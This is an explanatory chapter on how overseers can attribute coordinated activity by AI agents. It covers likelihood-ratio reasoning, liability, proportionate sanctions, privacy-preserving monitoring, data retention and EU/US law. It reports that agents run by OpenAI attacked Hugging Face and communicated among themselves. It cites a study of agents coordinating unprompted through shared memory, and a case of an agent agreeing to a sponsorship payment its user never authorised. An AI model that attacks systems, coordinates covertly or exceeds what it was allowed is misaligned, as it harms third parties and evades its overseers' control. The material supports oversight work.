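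## What a link proves and what may be done with it

OpenAI's confirmation established which company ran the agents on the German wiki, but not why so many of them behaved alike. Similar behaviour can have innocent causes, and even a correct link between two records may be weak evidence of what anyone intended. An overseer has to consider both problems before suspending, reporting or accusing anyone.

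### Five explanations for similar behaviour

Suppose ten agents try the same obscure web address within an hour. The table lists five possible explanations and the evidence that would help distinguish them.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| One person directs them | Their instructions share unusual wording, or their accounts share a payment card | The accounts have unrelated owners, and the agents repeat each other's work |
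| They communicate | An agent uses something that only another agent knew | The behaviour continues after someone closes the suspected channel |
| They are copies of one model with similar tasks | Fresh copies, run separately, do the same thing | Fresh copies rarely do it |
| They read the same public page | All of them opened a page containing the address first | Some acted before the page existed |
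| Chance | Unrelated agents often try that address | Unrelated agents almost never try it |

More than one explanation can be true at once. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran the same model on similar tasks, and they also communicated.

A division of labour is often better evidence of coordination than identical behaviour. If ten agents each picked one of ten addresses at random, the chance of no overlap would be about 1 in 2,800. Copies of one model would probably pick the same few addresses more often, so without coordination they would be even less likely to all pick different ones.

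An operator who controls the agents can test for communication by removing the suspected channel. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a place to store notes. Two of the agents each had half the input for one calculation, and no prompt mentioned other agents. When all four shared the store, both of these agents found the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version of the test and 47 of 50 in a second, separately built version. They never did when each agent had a private store and everything else stayed the same.

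The same study shows how copies of one model can appear to communicate on purpose. In 17 of 50 runs with GPT-5 nano, an agent read a value that another agent had written. But in 61 of the 76 such reads, the agent was looking for its own note and found that another agent had saved something under the same name. Many names were generic, such as "calc" and "temp". When Abrahamsson and colleagues counted only reads of names that the reader had not used itself, the number of runs fell from 17 to two.

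However, copies don't always make the same choice. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes games in which copies of one model had to settle on a shared convention without discussing it, and often failed. An overseer therefore can't assume that a shared model explains the resemblance.

### Two likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio is the probability of some evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under another. The match weight is its logarithm.

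Suppose the chance that all ten agents try the same address is 0.9 if they are coordinated and 0.6 if they merely run the same model. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, a match weight of about 0.6. If the overseer had put the chance of coordination at 10 percent, the odds rise from 1:9 to 1.5:9, which raises the chance to only 14 percent.

This evidence counts once, not once for each agent, because 0.6 is already the probability that all ten agents try the address, and the actions of copies of one model are not independent evidence. Counting it ten times would multiply the odds by about 58 (1.5 to the tenth power) and wrongly raise the chance from 10 percent to more than 86 percent.

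Suppose one agent invents the word "glimmerdock" for a server, and other agents later use it. The chance that they would use it is 0.5 if a channel exists between the agents and 0.000001 if none does. The ratio is 500,000, a match weight of 18.9. Even if the overseer had first put the odds of a channel at 1 to 1,000, they would now be 500 to 1, a probability of 99.8 percent.

The result depends heavily on the 0.000001 figure, which is hard to establish. If 1,000 isolated copies of the model never produced the word, the overseer could be fairly confident only that the word's probability is below about 0.003. The ratio would then be at least 167, enough to raise a 10 percent chance to about 95 percent. Showing directly that the probability is below one in a million would take about three million runs without the word.

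The word is also evidence only of a channel between the agents. The first agent may have posted it on a public page that the others found by searching, or one agent may have repeated it while warning the rest to stay away from the server. If agents with harmless aims would be just as likely to repeat the word as agents with harmful ones, the likelihood ratio for a shared harmful aim is 1, so the word is not evidence for or against such an aim.

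### Intent and responsibility

Joining a campaign's records can show what happened and in what order, but not that everyone who contributed knew about the plan. In the clinic example, the sub-agent that checked for old software had only a narrow instruction, and the freight firm didn't know its key had been used.

Lowenstein Sandler says that whether an agent knew it was acting on real systems may affect how investigators judge foreseeability and supervision, but does not by itself resolve any legal test of intent. The UK institute could not tell when, if ever, the agent in its exercise had understood that it was acting on real systems.

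For people, the law on joint wrongdoing offers a more useful test. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) cites an American legal restatement under which someone can be liable for acting as part of a common design, or for substantially assisting another person's breach of duty. The second rule usually requires that the person knew about the breach. Two people who knowingly ran different parts of an attack could both be liable. Someone whose stolen account supplied one part would not have joined a common design, though a court might still ask whether they had protected the account's key properly.

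Investigators should therefore look for what each person asked for, what they approved, and what they did after learning of the harm.

### Who should answer for the harm

Legal scholars disagree about whether responsibility should fall mainly on the user, the deployer (the company or person that puts the agent into service) or the developer of the model.

The case for holding the user liable comes from ordinary software. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of someone who uses ChatGPT to draft a contract that contains errors. Courts would probably hold the user liable, because the user directs the tool and is responsible for the final document. The paper argues that agents weaken this reasoning because people no longer decide on each action. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests a stricter rule based on Britain's Animals Act 1971, which can make the keeper of a dangerous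 animal liable without fault. Under this rule, a user who knew that an agent was dangerous and lost control of it would be liable for the harm. The rule would not apply if the agent had never misbehaved before, because the user would have had no reason to think it dangerous.

The argument for holding the deployer responsible is that it controls the agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* expects courts to treat an agent as the deployer's instrument, especially if the deployer can configure, constrain and stop it. A forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, goes further and would treat the attack on Hugging Face as if OpenAI itself had carried it out. It argues that full responsibility makes the party best able to prevent harm invest in preventing it. A similar rule already applies to staff, and eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack,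 who is legally responsible?* reports that OpenAI would have been liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's chief executive said the company would not take legal action at that time.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reviews scholarship under which developers could be liable for a defective design or have to give up profits made unjustly at others' expense. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies this idea to sub-agents. If a developer's design prevents users from seeing what sub-agents do, the users' failure to intervene should not excuse the developer. A malicious prompt may shift the main responsibility to the user, but a developer that negligently made the tool easy to exploit could still share responsibility.

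In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo says American courts are unlikely under current law to impose strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, on AI makers if they consider AI socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, often with records that only the company has. Anat Lior, another law professor, replies that courts can sometimes infer fault from the event itself, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. Inferring fault may be harder when a plan is split among many agents, because each step can look lawful.

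Yao would divide responsibility by using the agent's log to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. In one of the paper's cases, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had authorised the outreach but not the payment. This method suits a single user and agent, but a plan split across sessions may depart from what was authorised at a different point in each one.

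Responsibility for a split plan seems to depend on how the plan arose. A person who deliberately divides an attack among many sessions should bear the main responsibility, because only that person knows the whole plan. When isolated agents start cooperating, the deployer has a stronger duty to answer for it than the developer, since the deployer chose the agents' tasks and could have watched all of them. In the Hugging Face case, this distinction would have made little difference because OpenAI was both.

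### Matching the action to the evidence

Acting on a link makes sense when the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm. If acting on a correct link prevents damage B and acting on a wrong one causes damage H, the probability that the link is correct should be above H / (H + B).

Suppose delaying a request for two hours would prevent $10,000 of damage if it came from an attacker, but cost an innocent customer $500. The delay is worthwhile if the probability that the request came from an attacker is above 500 / 10,500, or about 5 percent. Suspending the account might prevent $50,000 of damage if it belonged to an attacker, but cost an innocent business $200,000. Suspension is worthwhile only if the probability that the account belongs to an attacker is above 200,000 / 250,000, or 80 percent. The figures are invented, but they show why a weak link can justify a short delay and still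 be far too weak to justify a suspension.

| Action | Evidence that could justify it | Harm to an innocent person |
|---|---|---|
| Closer watching | One weak link, such as similar tools and start times | Some loss of privacy |
| Short delay | Several weak links and a risky request | Interrupted work |
| Suspension | A strong link that outsiders could not easily forge, and a check for account theft | Loss of a service, and perhaps of income |
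| Report to authorities | Evidence of a serious crime or danger | An investigation, and a record that may be hard to correct |
| Public accusation | Independent evidence that identifies the principal | Lasting damage to reputation |

The evidence for a link must support the specific claim that an action depends on. A shared password may be enough to suspend two accounts but not to name their owner in public. Hugging Face's chief executive correctly suspected a leading AI company because of the attack's sophistication. But as Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* points out, "suspicion is not attribution", and only OpenAI's investigation confirmed the suspicion.

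These actions don't always have to come in order. If someone's life may be in danger, an overseer should contact the authorities sooner, because they can obtain records that the overseer can't. The report to them should separate what is in the logs from what the overseer infers. Replacing a stolen key needs less evidence than suspending its owner.

False alarms are likely to outnumber real campaigns in live traffic, so even a careful company will sometimes suspend innocent people. If the model company suspended the freight firm for sorting the clinic's patient files, the firm could lose the software that handles its invoices because of something a thief did. An appeal should give the firm a chance to explain this:

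1. The company tells the customer which account and dates are involved and what kind of activity caused the suspension. It can withhold the exact detection rule, which would help attackers.
2. Someone who did not make the original decision reads the underlying records as well as the summary.
3. The customer can supply evidence, such as a travel record, a server owner's permission for a scan, or proof that someone stole a key.
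4. If the link was false, the company restores the account and corrects any report it sent to others.
5. The company also records that the two accounts must not be linked again on the same evidence. Otherwise, the next automated search may repeat the mistake.

### The privacy cost of reading across accounts

To find a campaign spread over several accounts, a company has to store and compare the conversations of many people who have done nothing wrong. The comparison can also reveal more than any one conversation. If someone asks about an illness from a private account and about a work project from an office account, linking the two accounts lets the company, and perhaps the employer, learn who is ill.

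Pseudonyms reduce this risk. The monitoring system can replace each account name with a code made from the name and a secret key, so analysts can compare accounts without seeing whose they are. Only a separate team can turn a code back into a name, and only after the evidence passes a set threshold. But the conversations may still contain names, and changing the key regularly to protect people also breaks links between older and newer records.

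Another approach shows analysts groups of conversations instead of individual ones. Clio, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, uses a model to summarise conversations without private details, group similar summaries, and describe each group. It hides groups that are too small, since these could identify someone. The approach works well for finding large numbers of similar requests, and Anthropic has used it to find a network of accounts producing spam. A careful campaign of five dissimilar sessions would probably not form a group large enough to be shown.

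Privacy-preserving record linkage lets two organisations find matching records without showing each other the rest. In a simple version, both hash their rare strings with the same secret key and compare the hashes, which finds only exact matches. To find near matches, they can break each string into short pieces and hash those. "Smith" and "Smyth" each contain four two-letter pieces and share two of them, "sm" and "th". Hashed pieces reveal more than hashed whole strings, because common pieces can be recognised by their frequency. Anyone who obtains the key can also test guesses, so a third party without the key should do the comparison.

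Deleting data quickly limits how much a company can reveal or lose, but also how far back it can look. If the company keeps data for 30 days and an attacker waits 31 days between steps, it never holds records of two steps at once. Keeping hashes of rare strings after the conversations are deleted would preserve some links with less harm to privacy than keeping the conversations.

### When the provider keeps no data

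Some business customers have zero data retention, an agreement under which the model company doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing safety systems for these customers judge each interaction separately, so they can miss a plan split across several interactions.

Anthropic introduced 30-day retention with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 for this reason. Its terms let it keep data longer for a safety investigation or a legal duty. Many customers objected, especially those in regulated industries. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a compromise, due to reach customers in phases from autumn 2026. Customers can keep the data in their own cloud storage, where Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of it for misuse and stolen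 credentials. Alerts go to the customer, whose staff can review them.

Until that system is ready, eligible customers have zero retention. For those using Claude Fable 5 or 5.1 through Amazon's Bedrock service, zero retention ends on December 31, 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Amazon will then keep their traffic for up to 30 days but will not share it with the model's developer.

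OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August. Its software looks for patterns across related interactions, while OpenAI's staff receive only the type and severity of an alert. Customers can share the content if they want to appeal or help an investigation.

These systems should detect much more than checks on single interactions do, but they leave attribution partly to the customer. If the freight firm stored its own records, it could learn from an alert that someone had used its key to sort patient files. It would not know about the server scans under account A. The model company would know about the scans but could not read the records of the sorting. Neither company said in its announcement whether its software can compare records held by different customers, which this case requires.

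The customer may also be the attacker, and an attacker who controls the storage may be able to delete the evidence or ignore the alert. A model company could reduce this risk by keeping a hash of each record and requiring customers to preserve flagged records, but it could not recover anything a customer had already deleted.

### Sharing between providers

If model companies shared server addresses, hashes of malicious files and rare strings, they could connect the parts of a plan that uses several companies' models. A storage account that both Hugging Face and OpenAI had found connected their investigations in much the same way.

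Sharing also spreads mistakes. If one company wrongly flags a customer and others act on the flag, the customer could lose access to every major model at once. An attacker could cause this by planting a rival's server address in a malicious session. Competing companies could also misuse shared information about customers.

A subtler danger is counting the same evidence twice. Suppose company X flags an account with a match weight of 4, and company Y suspends the same customer only because of that flag. If X then treats the suspension as independent confirmation, its total rises to 8 although nobody has learned anything new. That increase multiplies the apparent odds of the link by 16.

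It would be safer to share technical clues before customer names, say where each clue came from, and give it an expiry date. Each company should find evidence in its own records before suspending anyone, and share corrections as widely as it shared the original warning.

### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act contains the most direct duties to keep logs, but they don't apply yet. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require providers (the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market) and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, says otherwise. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left those periods unchanged but postponed the duties:

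| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | December 2, 2027 |
| Systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

Many coding and office agents are not high-risk under the Act, so these duties may never apply to them. Even where they do apply, Article 12 prescribes few specific fields, so a log could probably comply without the parent and trace identifiers that an investigator needs to link agents.

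Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or sooner after a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The 2026 regulation postponed the rules that define high-risk systems but not Article 73 itself, so the article probably has little practical effect before December 2027. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

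The European Union also gave the AI Office new powers over many systems whose developer also made the underlying model. The office can order a company to retain the data and documents needed to check whether it is following the Act. Developers of high-risk systems in this group will report serious incidents to the office, which must pass the information to national authorities. An order to retain data helps an investigation only if it comes before the company deletes the relevant data.

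The EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits what a company may do with logs about people. The company needs a legal basis, such as a legitimate interest in security, and may keep only the data it needs, for only as long as necessary. Pseudonymous records still count as personal data for a company that can reverse the pseudonyms. The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, which could include suspending an account a person needs for work. It gives extra protection to data about criminal offences, so a shared list of suspected attackers would need a firmer legal basis than a shared list of malicious files.

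EU law on compensation is changing as well. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. A new product liability directive, due to apply from December 9, 2026, will make it easier to claim for harm caused by defective commercial software, including AI.

The United States has narrower rules. According to Yao, California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical incidents, and the state's AB 316 prevents defendants from avoiding liability simply by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) explains that a 2026 Colorado law divides liability between developers and deployers according to their share of the fault, but only in certain discrimination cases. Existing laws on computer crime, privacy and consumer protection may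 also apply. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face attack.
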